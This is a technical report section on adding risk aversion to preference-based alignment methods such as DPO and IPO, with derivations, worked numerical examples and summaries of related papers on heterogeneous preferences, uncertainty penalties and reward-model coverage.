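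They prove that, if the data cover all pairs equally, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO. With unlimited data, DPO's implied reward ranks responses by their probability of beating an alternative drawn from the distribution that produced the dataset's responses.

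Suppose the ten reward models in the example represent ten equal groups of people, and each group chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. Pooled over the groups, people prefer A to B 71.4 percent of the time, A to C 94.4 percent and B to C 98.2 percent. These frequencies correspond to reward gaps of 0.92, 2.83 and 4. No single reward can fit all three, because the gap between A and C would have to be 4.92, the sum of the other two.

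If the data contain each pair equally often, minimizing the DPO loss gives A an implied reward 0.76 higher than B's, and B an implied reward 2.95 higher than C's. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.359, 0.593 and 0.047. The disagreement about A reduces the gap between B and C from 4 to 2.95, although everyone agrees on that gap. If the data contained only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the gaps would be 0.92 and 4. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which doubling one response's share of the data, from 2 to 4 percent, reverses the order of the other two.

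None of these gaps comes from a risk-averse evaluation, which at $\lambda = 1$ puts A 1.42 below B. Pooled labels also contain little information about how bad a bad outcome is. If the two dissenting groups valued A at −20 instead of −2, the share of people preferring A to B would fall only from 71.4 to 70.5 percent, while A's certainty equivalent would fall to −18.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a program for low-income students. The minority who need the information lose far more when it is missing than the majority gain, but each comparison counts equally.

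Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited pooled comparisons, no algorithm can always recover even the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous preference model with at least two types of user. Average reward is the entropic risk at $\lambda = 0$, and ranking by risk-averse certainty equivalents requires at least as much knowledge about the spread of opinion as ranking by average reward.

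Pooled labels give the risk-averse ranking under mild conditions if the random part of the reward has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. A risk functional with the translation property then subtracts the same amount from every reward, so risk aversion does not change the ranking.

Borda count sometimes looks risk-averse. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader judging summaries. One type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another swaps the values for long and short, and the last values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO, which ranks by Borda count, prefers medium ones. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion". A developer with entropic risk aversion above about 0.21 would also choose medium summaries, since no reader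 values them at 0. The agreement is fragile because medium summaries beat either alternative only 50.3 percent of the time.

Extra information about who gave each label can help. Shirali and colleagues correct the DPO loss with an estimate of how much the reward difference varies between people, which requires pairs of comparisons labeled by the same person. Their correction is an approximation for small disagreements, and it is less accurate than the uncorrected formula for A against B. People prefer A 71.4 percent of the time, while the uncorrected formula predicts 73.1 percent and the corrected one predicts 54.9 percent. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when annotator types are unknown, preferences over three responses are necessary, not just comparisons of two.

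Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of rewards for each response, choosing it to make the observed comparisons likely. The data do not determine this distribution on their own, so the result also depends on the assumed form of the model. They trained reward models on a dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm.

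| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from using the low quantile, since the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means. A harmful but helpful answer scores high under one standard and low under the other, so its low quantile is poor. The test covers the reward model's rankings, not the behavior of a policy trained on it.

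Uncertainty can also come from scarce data, and more labels reduce this kind. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, assign wider reward distributions to outcomes that people have rarely compared, and train a policy to maximize CVaR. They report that its worst-case performance in robot control is better than that of other methods.

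### Uncertainty-penalized DPO

If a separate estimate of the uncertainty is available, it can enter the DPO loss directly. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a penalty $u(x,y)$, the standard deviation of the reward model's score, from each reward. The optimal policy is the Gibbs policy for $r - u$, so the true reward is the scaled log-ratio plus $u$ plus a constant. Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

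$$\mathcal{L}_u = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)] + u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

The loss takes the reward difference from the labels and the uncertainty from the ensemble. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, the policy that minimizes the loss has the log-ratios of the certainty equivalent $r - u$. Uncertainty reduces the upward push on a preferred response and increases the downward push on a rejected one. For normally distributed rewards, the mean minus one standard deviation is the CVaR of the worst 38 percent of outcomes. For response A, this value is 0, the same as under the Gaussian rule at $\lambda = 1$.

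With a certainty equivalent, equal uncertainties should cancel, because two equally uncertain responses deserve the same deduction. Houliston and colleagues consider this a drawback, and their preferred version avoids it by multiplying each reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. But this moves negative rewards toward zero, so uncertainty raises the reward of a bad response. Which rewards are negative is also arbitrary, because preferences determine rewards only up to an additive constant.

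The multiplication also prevents the normalizer from canceling, because the factor $e^{u/\tau}$ on $\beta\log Z$ depends on the response. Houliston and colleagues drop the term because, they argue, $Z$ is usually close to 1. In the example with $u = 2$ for A, zero for B and C, and $\tau = 4$, the optimal policy has $\beta\log Z = 0.81$. Dropping the term changes the loss's computed difference between A and B from the true value of 1 to 0.48.

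The experiment used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), trained on the Anthropic HH dialogues, and five reward models to estimate uncertainty. The scores below are averages over 500 test prompts at medium penalty strengths, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.026 |
| DPO | −0.001 |
| Subtracted penalty | 0.021 |
| Multiplied penalty | 0.099 |
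| Preferred responses in the data | 0.306 |

The subtracted penalty gave no clear improvement, and it scored slightly below DPO at the weakest and strongest settings. The multiplied penalty did better at all three strengths. But the evidence is weak, because the scores come from the reward-model ensemble, which picks the preferred response only 67 percent of the time. When one model trained with a subtracted penalty was asked which herbs cure cancer, it produced a list that included prescription drugs and a lampshade. The ensemble gave this list a score of 3.125 and gave 0.648 to the human-preferred answer, which warned against using herbs.

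### Risk over rewards and responses together

A developer may be averse to both kinds of risk and evaluate the reward that a user actually receives, which depends on the sampled response and on its uncertain reward. For an optimized certainty equivalent of this pooled reward, the exchange of maximizations used for the sampled response goes through as before and gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(R(y) - \eta^*)\big]\Big),$$

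where $u$ is now the utility and all responses share the level $\eta^*$. In general the expected utility in the exponent is not a function of the response's own certainty equivalent. For entropic risk it is, because

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R(y)}\big] = -\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\lambda c(y)}\big].$$

One can therefore replace every uncertain reward by its certainty equivalent and then treat the rewards as known, provided that $\lambda$ is the same in both steps. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the optimal probabilities in the example are 0.243 for A, 0.757 for B and about 6 in 100,000 for C. A's probability is lower because of aversion to disagreement, and C's is close to zero because of aversion to bad draws.

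CVaR does not combine in this way. Suppose a policy gives A and B equally often, with $\alpha = 0.2$. The CVaR of A is −2 and that of B is 1, so the CVaR of these two values across responses is −2. The pooled reward is −2 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.4, so its CVaR is $(0.1\cdot(-2) + 0.1\cdot 1)/0.2 = -0.5$. The two-step calculation exaggerates the risk to the user because it takes the worst fifth of responses after already taking the worst fifth of each response's rewards.

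The optimal policy also keeps the Gibbs form when the risk comes from what follows a token. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a token as the risk-adjusted value of the continuations that the reference policy would produce after it. The trained policy does not affect this value, so the optimal probability of each token is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{value}/\beta)$, normalized given the text so far. The normalizer now differs from one position to the next and no longer cancels between two responses. The paper's loss, Ra-DPO, therefore corrects DPO's log-ratios with a risk measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference, summed over the tokens of each response.

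## What pairwise preferences reveal about the reward behind a risk-averse policy

DPO fits differences of log-ratios to people's choices, and these correspond to reward differences only under the risk-neutral objective. If the developer is averse to the risk in the sampled response, the optimal policy's log-ratio is instead a concave function of the reward. Inverting that function and inserting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that is fragile for entropic risk and incomplete for CVaR. If people's choices follow the transformed reward, the loss is exactly DPO's, and the trained policy does not depend on the developer's attitude to risk. Derivations and numbers below without a named source are this report's own.

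### Inverting the optimal policy

Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of the optimal policy for an optimized certainty equivalent, with the prompt left out of the notation. The policy has the Gibbs form for the score $u(r-\eta^*)$, so

$$u\big(r(y)-\eta^*\big) = c + \beta\,\ell(y), \qquad c = \beta\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the policy's normalizer.

If $u$ is strictly increasing, the reward is $r(y) = \eta^* + u^{-1}(c + \beta\,\ell(y))$. Subtracting two rewards removes $\eta^*$, but the normalization constant $c$ is inside $u^{-1}$, so it cancels only if $u^{-1}$ is affine, which is the risk-neutral case. In f-DPO, and for certainty-equivalent rewards, the normalization constant is added to the reward, so it cancels.

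For entropic risk, $u^{-1}(s) = -\tfrac1\lambda\log(1-\lambda s)$, and the reward difference between a preferred and a rejected response is

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \frac1\lambda\log\frac{1-\lambda\,(c+\beta\,\ell(y_l))}{1-\lambda\,(c+\beta\,\ell(y_w))}.$$

Putting this difference inside $\sigma$ gives the Bradley–Terry model for the entropic policy. In the three-response example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the scaled log-ratios are 0.957 for A and 0.124 for B, and $c = -0.442$. The fraction is $1.317/0.485$, and its logarithm is the true gap of 1. Setting $c$ to zero would give a gap of 3.0, and varying $c$ could give any positive gap.

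Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. With $c$ held fixed, the same change alters the entropic reward difference, which therefore depends on the size of the two probabilities as well as their ratio.

### A loss that needs the KL divergence

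The constant is less mysterious than a sum over all possible texts. At the optimum, the reference level satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u'(r-\eta^*)] = 1$. For entropic risk $u' = 1 - \lambda u$, so the average of $u$ under the optimal policy is zero. Averaging $c + \beta\,\ell(y)$ over that policy then gives

$$c = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The 0.442 in the example is the KL penalty of the optimal policy. Replacing $\pi^*$ by a trainable policy, and writing $K$ for its KL divergence from the reference on the prompt, gives a loss without unknown constants:

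$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\frac1\lambda\log\frac{1+\lambda\beta\,[K-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)]}{1+\lambda\beta\,[K-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)]}\bigg)\bigg].$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this loss becomes the DPO loss. But estimating $K$ requires fresh samples from the current policy for every prompt, so the method loses much of DPO's simplicity. Ra-DPO, the token-level method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids sampling because its correction at each position is an average over the next token, which can be computed from the two models' next-token probabilities.

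The loss is also defined only while every log-ratio in the data stays below $K + 1/(\lambda\beta)$. At the start of training, $K = 0$ and this bound is 0.25 in the example. For a 100-token response, that is an average log-probability increase of 0.0025 per token, which an ordinary gradient step could exceed.

The predicted reward of a bad response falls only logarithmically as its log-ratio decreases. For C's predicted reward to be 4 below B's, training must lower C's log-probability by 17.6.

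Even a perfect fit may not identify the best policy, because the inversion uses only the condition for a stationary point. In the earlier two-response example, both local optima imply the same reward gap of 1, so the loss is the same at both.

### What CVaR hides

For lower-tail CVaR, the scaled log-ratio is $\min(r,\eta^*)/\alpha$ plus a constant. Its information about a pair of responses depends on where their rewards lie:

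- If both rewards are below $\eta^*$, the gap is $r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \alpha\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]$. The constant cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss with coefficient $\alpha\beta$.
- If only the preferred response is above $\eta^*$, the same expression is a lower bound on the gap.
- If both are at or above $\eta^*$, the log-ratios are equal, and any two rewards in that region fit.

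At least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the policy's responses have rewards at or above $\eta^*$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$, two independent samples both fall in the uninformative region at least 90 percent of the time.

Applying the loss with coefficient $\alpha\beta$ to every pair does not solve the problem. In the running example $\alpha\beta = 0.2$, and ordinary DPO with that coefficient produces A 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent under the CVaR optimum. To drop the uninformative pairs, a developer would have to know which rewards exceed $\eta^*$, and $\eta^*$ depends on the rewards of all the reference policy's responses.

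### Reading a risk-averse policy with DPO's formula

People often score responses with a DPO model's implied reward, and some reward model benchmarks do the same. If the policy is risk-averse, that reward predicts the wrong choices. The table uses $\beta = 4$, entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$ and CVaR with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Policy | Formula applied to its log-ratios | People prefer A to B | People prefer B to C |
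|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimum | DPO | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Entropic optimum | DPO | 69.7% | over 99.9% |
| Entropic optimum | Inverted, with $c$ set to zero | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| Entropic optimum | Inverted, with the correct $c$ | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| CVaR optimum | DPO | 50% | over 99.9% |
| CVaR optimum | Inverted | 50% or more | 98.2% or more |

The entropic policy's error on A and B is small enough to look like noise, and a common kind of test would miss it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) defines contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, with half credit for ties. On comparisons of A with B, the risk-neutral and entropic policies both score 73.1 percent, because the concave transformation preserves the order of rewards. The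 CVaR policy scores 50 percent. A calibration test, which compares predicted with actual choice frequencies, would detect both policies' errors.

### The same loss under the opposite assumption

So far the Bradley–Terry model has applied to the raw reward. Suppose instead that people's choices follow the transformed score:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2) = \sigma\big(u(r(y_1)-\eta^*) - u(r(y_2)-\eta^*)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)]\big).$$

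The constant $c$ cancels, so the right-hand side and the loss are the same as DPO's. Under this assumption, training with a risk-averse objective therefore gives the same policy as running ordinary DPO on the same data.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Comparisons show which of two given texts a person prefers. Even unlimited comparisons determine only how often people choose each text in the pairs they saw.
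2. Minimizing the DPO loss fits the difference of scaled log-ratios to the log-odds of those frequencies.
3. The trained policy therefore depends on the frequencies, the reference policy and $\beta$, but not on $\lambda$ or $\alpha$.
4. Aversion to the sampled response's risk changes the optimal policy by replacing $r$ with $u(r-\eta^*)$. The frequencies determine a score, and they fit equally well whether that score is the reward or its transformation.

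Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the result of the middle steps as a formula. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, perfect training by DPO or RLHF gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

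The DPO derivation needs only the difference of log-ratios, whichever response the policy favors. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods agree only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. The running example violates this condition, since people prefer A but the risk-neutral optimum produces B more often. Chen and colleagues' formula still gives the correct ratio of A's probability to B's in that optimum, $0.5\cdot(0.731/0.269)^{1/4} = 0.642 = 0.377/0.587$. Yang and colleagues' objection applies when every label for a pair goes the same way. No finite reward gap fits such labels, and DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

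The same policy can be optimal for different rewards under different attitudes to risk. In the example, the risk-neutral optimal policy is for reward gaps of 1 between A and B and 4 between B and C. By the formula for $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, that policy is also optimal for a developer with $\lambda = 1$ if the gaps are 1.67 and 1.45. Someone who sees only the policy cannot know whether C has a very low reward or the developer is risk-averse.

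Testing whether choices fit the Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish the two readings. Wills and colleagues prove that choices fit the model if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses, from A to B, B to C and back to A. Both readings satisfy this because both use differences of a single score. The test does detect other failures, such as the earlier example where two groups in ten disliked A and the pooled log-odds sum to $0.92 + 4 - 2.83 = 2.09$ rather than zero. People's preferences can also be cyclic, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces this to different attributes deciding different comparisons.

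The transformed score is still a strange model of a rater, because $\eta^*$ depends on the reference policy and $\beta$. If the rewards stay at 2, 1 and −3 and $\lambda = 1$, raters comparing the same two texts would have to prefer A to B 69.7 percent of the time when the developer plans to train with $\beta = 4$, but 73.0 percent when $\beta = 1$. Bradley–Terry on the raw reward is a more plausible model of someone comparing two finished texts, but we cannot confirm from the choices that raters follow it.

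### Changing the model, the data or the objective

Assuming that choices follow the raw reward changes the preference model and leads to the inverted loss. Other changes to the loss may look cautious without expressing the same aversion. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which builds sets of labels designed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. When a set contains only one label, the method treats it as correct and subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the predicted gap in its favor from the log-likelihood. For a single pair, the optimal predicted probability of that label is then $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap between B and C could not exceed 2.94, whereas aversion to bad responses at $\lambda = 1$ enlarges it from 4 to 70.6.

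Different data could measure risk aversion directly. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) infers it from choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, once the person's utilities for the outcomes are known. One could ask people to choose between a model that always gives B and one that gives C with probability $q$ and A otherwise. A risk-neutral person accepts the second model for any $q$ below 20 percent. With entropic risk, the limit is 16 percent at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.2 percent at $\lambda = 1$. Once ordinary comparisons have given the rewards, $\lambda$ can be calculated from the limit a person reports.

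Preference queries have to compare gambles rather than sampled outputs, because comparing samples can favor the policy with higher variance. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example in which an erratic policy scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while a steady policy scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The erratic policy wins 70 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher even with unlimited data, although its mean score is 0.7 and the steady policy's is 0.85.

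Numerical ratings are another option, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) studies how to use them alongside comparisons. But they would separate the two readings only if they measured the reward itself on an evenly spaced scale, and a rater's habits could distort that scale too.

A developer can also add risk aversion to the objective after learning the reward, without changing the preference model or the data. Liu and colleagues describe standard risk-averse RLHF as fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then optimizing CVaR. DPO allows a version of this without a separate reward model.

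### A two-stage repair

Train ordinary DPO with some coefficient $\beta_1$, and take $\hat r(y) = \beta_1$ times its log-ratio as the reward. With a perfect fit, $\hat r = r - k$, where $k$ is an unknown constant for each prompt. Then sample responses from the reference policy, score them with $\hat r$ and find the level $\hat\eta$ that maximizes

$$G_{\hat r}(\eta) = \eta + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{u(\hat r-\eta)/\beta}\big] = G_r(\eta+k) - k.$$

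The maximum is at $\hat\eta = \eta^* - k$, so $\hat r - \hat\eta = r - \eta^*$ and the unknown constant cancels. The last step is to train a policy from the reference model with any method for maximizing the KL-regularized mean, using $u(\hat r-\hat\eta)$ as the reward. For CVaR, this is the method of Wang and colleagues with DPO's implied reward in place of a known one.

In the example, DPO with $\beta_1 = 4$ gives implied rewards 1.087 below the true ones. The search for entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$ then gives $\hat\eta = 0.189$, also 1.087 below the true level, and the final policy is exactly the risk-averse optimum. The coefficient $\beta_1$ need not equal $\beta$, because DPO fits the product of the coefficient and the log-ratio.

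Rejection sampling can replace the second training run. Since the entropic utility never exceeds $1/\lambda$, one can draw a response from the reference policy and accept it with probability

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\lambda\beta}\,e^{-\lambda(\hat r(y)-\hat\eta)}\Big),$$

drawing again after each rejection. The accepted responses follow the risk-averse optimum exactly. In the example, the procedure accepts A 88.6 percent of the time, B 71.9 percent and C about once in 65 million draws, and needs 1.4 draws per answer on average. For CVaR, it accepts every response at or above $\hat\eta$, and those below it with probability $e^{-(\hat\eta-\hat r)/(\alpha\beta)}$. The cost is that each draw needs a score from the DPO model.

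Running DPO a second time is less attractive. A developer could relabel pairs of reference samples with the probabilities $\sigma(u(\hat r_1-\hat\eta) - u(\hat r_2-\hat\eta))$, and the risk-averse policy minimizes the DPO loss on these labels. But to reach that minimum, the policy would need a gap of 70.6 between B and C. At a gap of 10, the loss on that pair is already below 0.0001, so training would probably stop early, with C still appearing in 0.8 percent of answers.

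### Scale, coverage and fit

The repair assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model in the raw reward, measured on the right scale. If the true choice probability is instead $\sigma(2[r_1-r_2])$, DPO recovers doubled rewards. Training on them with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$ is the same as training on the true rewards with $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 2$. If the choices already followed a transformed reward, the repair would apply risk aversion twice.

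*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the way data is collected can unintentionally fix the scale. If a developer draws preferred responses from $p_+$ and rejected ones independently from $p_-$, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the score $\log(p_+/p_-)$. This happens when a strong model writes all the preferred answers and a weak one writes all the rejected ones. The score then measures how much more typical a text is of the strong model than of the weak one, and a value of $\lambda$ applied to it has no clear meaning.

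Majority labels also remove the reward's scale. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority choice, and Hahami and colleagues observe that a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent one then receive the same label. A model trained on many single-rater labels can still recover the preference frequencies if it generalizes across similar pairs, but majority labels push every estimated reward gap toward infinity.

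The reward scale also has no common zero across prompts, so the repair needs a separate CVaR level for each prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that utilities are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. A single CVaR level for all prompts together would require knowing whether a poor answer to one prompt is worse than a poor answer to another, which can't be learned from comparisons within prompts.

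Risk aversion also depends most on the responses that appear least often in the data. If the reference policy produced C once in a thousand answers, about 20 of 10,000 random pairs would include C. Even if all 20 compared C with B, C would lose every comparison 70 percent of the time, in which case the data would set no upper limit on the gap.

Overstating how bad C is does little harm here, because the risk-averse policy avoids it anyway, but understating it is harmful. If raters mislabel one comparison in ten at random, B's share of wins against C falls from 98.2 to 88.6 percent, and the fitted reward gap between them falls from 4 to about 2. With C's reward at −1 instead of −3 and the other rewards unchanged, the repair at $\lambda = 1$ gives C 1.6 percent of the time.

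Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a "connectivity" score, which is low when two reward functions can agree on the comparisons in the data but differ on the responses of interest. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average reward margin | Accuracy |
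|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the test questions and the lowest accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and another reward model supplied the test labels. General-purpose comparisons could likewise provide little information about harmful answers.

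When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, more data does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training in this case converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for preferences that did not fit the model and 2.8 for those that did.

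A model trained with DPO may also be far from the optimum of the DPO objective. Chen and colleagues estimated how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred answer the higher probability, after adjusting for length. For the chat model Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median estimate over a range of $\beta$ was 98 percent, but the model did so only 54 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also cite findings that DPO's implied rewards tend to overfit, growing without limit, and that they generalize much worse than separate reward models to data unlike the training data. The repair depends on this generalization because it scores new samples that no one has compared.

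A developer can check the fit of the implied reward before the second stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on comparisons held out from training, and by the behavior it produces, rather than by its raw scores. The held-out comparisons here should include many poor responses. If the implied reward performs poorly on them, a separately trained reward model can replace it without changing the rest of the procedure.

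## Objectives built on preference probabilities, and risk over the comparison response

The two-stage repair uses rewards derived from choice frequencies through the Bradley–Terry model. The Ψ-preference objective of Azar and colleagues instead scores a response directly by how likely people are to prefer it to a comparison response. Aversion to risk over the comparison response changes the version of this objective that leads to identity preference optimization (IPO), but not the version that leads to DPO. Derivations and numbers without a named source are this report's own.

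### The Ψ-preference objective

Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be a fixed distribution of comparison responses. For a nondecreasing function $\Psi$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the objective, as Houliston and colleagues restate it, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

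The inner mean is a fixed number $s(y)$ for each response, so this is the ordinary KL-regularized problem with $s$ as the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big].$$

Suppose $\Psi$ is the logit, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is the inverse of the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\Psi(p(y\succ y')) = r(y) - r(y')$, so $s(y)$ is $r(y)$ minus the mean reward of the comparison responses, which doesn't depend on $y$. The optimum is therefore the Gibbs policy for $r$, which is DPO's target, for any $\mu$.

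If $\Psi(q) = q$, the score is the average win rate, and the result is IPO. The next table shows the results of both choices for the three-response example with $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

| Response | Logit score | Probability, $\beta = 4$ | Average win rate | Probability, $\beta = 4$ | Probability, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.377 | 0.688 | 0.314 | 0.415 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.587 | 0.479 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
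| C | −3.9 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.040 |

Win rates differ by at most 1, so with the same $\beta$ the penalty is much heavier relative to the score, and the IPO policy stays close to the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives the harmful response C about as rarely as DPO's target does at $\beta = 4$. Win rates also change the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. The gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B in reward, but only twice as large in win rate. C already loses almost every comparison, so if its reward fell from −3 to −30, its win rate would fall only from 0.063 to 0.050.

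### How IPO learns win rates from single labels

IPO trains on the same pairs as DPO but with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If people prefer one response in a pair with probability $p$, the expected IPO loss is smallest when the difference between the two responses' log-ratios is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. When everyone prefers the same response, IPO limits this difference to $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO keeps increasing it without limit. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this overfitting.

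With many responses, no set of log-ratios need match every pair exactly. If the two responses of each pair are independent draws from $\mu$, setting the derivative with respect to $\ell(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\Big[\ell(y) - \ell(y') - \frac{p(y\succ y') - \frac12}{\beta}\Big] = 0,$$

and therefore $\ell(y)$ is the average win rate divided by $\beta$, plus a constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove this equivalence for any preference probabilities, whether or not they fit the Bradley–Terry model. (Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one here.)

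The identity is special because a label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so averages of labels estimate $p$ itself but not a curved function of $p$ such as the logit. DPO avoids this problem by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, and when that model doesn't hold, it no longer optimizes the logit objective. In the earlier example where two of ten groups disliked A, the DPO loss with equally frequent pairs gave reward gaps of 0.76 between A and B and 2.95 between B and C, whereas the mean logits against a uniform $\mu$ give 0.22 and 3.30.

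IPO's target depends on $\mu$ even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, which is a drawback. If every comparison response were C, the win rates of A and B would be 0.993 and 0.982, a gap of 0.011. If every comparison response were A, the gap would be 0.231. DPO's gap is 1 in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a condition that A and B satisfy, shifting $\mu$ toward better responses always widens the gap between two responses' win rates. Developers who draw each round's comparisons from the latest policy can therefore end up with a policy that puts almost all its probability on a few responses.

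Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores still rank the responses correctly for every $\mu$. Chen and colleagues show that this fails for general preferences. With more than two responses, there are acyclic preferences for which the choice of $\mu$ alone can put the best response in any position except last.

### Two meanings of Ψ

The letter $\Psi$ sometimes denotes a different function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits Azar and colleagues with a "ΨPO" loss, $\mathbb{E}[\Psi(z)]$, in which $\Psi$ is a convex function of the margin $z = \beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]$. Tang and colleagues study convex losses of this kind in "Generalized Preference Optimization". This $\Psi$ acts on the model's log-ratios and training minimizes its mean, whereas the $\Psi$ in Azar and colleagues' objective acts on people's preference probabilities and training maximizes its mean.

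One can translate between the two for a single pair. If $f$ is the convex loss, the margin $z$ that minimizes $p f(z) + (1-p)f(-z)$ is a function of $p$, and this function plays the role of $\Psi$ in the original objective.

| Method | Loss $f(z)$ | Best margin for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| IPO | $(z - \tfrac12)^2$ | $p - \tfrac12$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | $1$ if $p > \tfrac12$, $-1$ if $p < \tfrac12$ |

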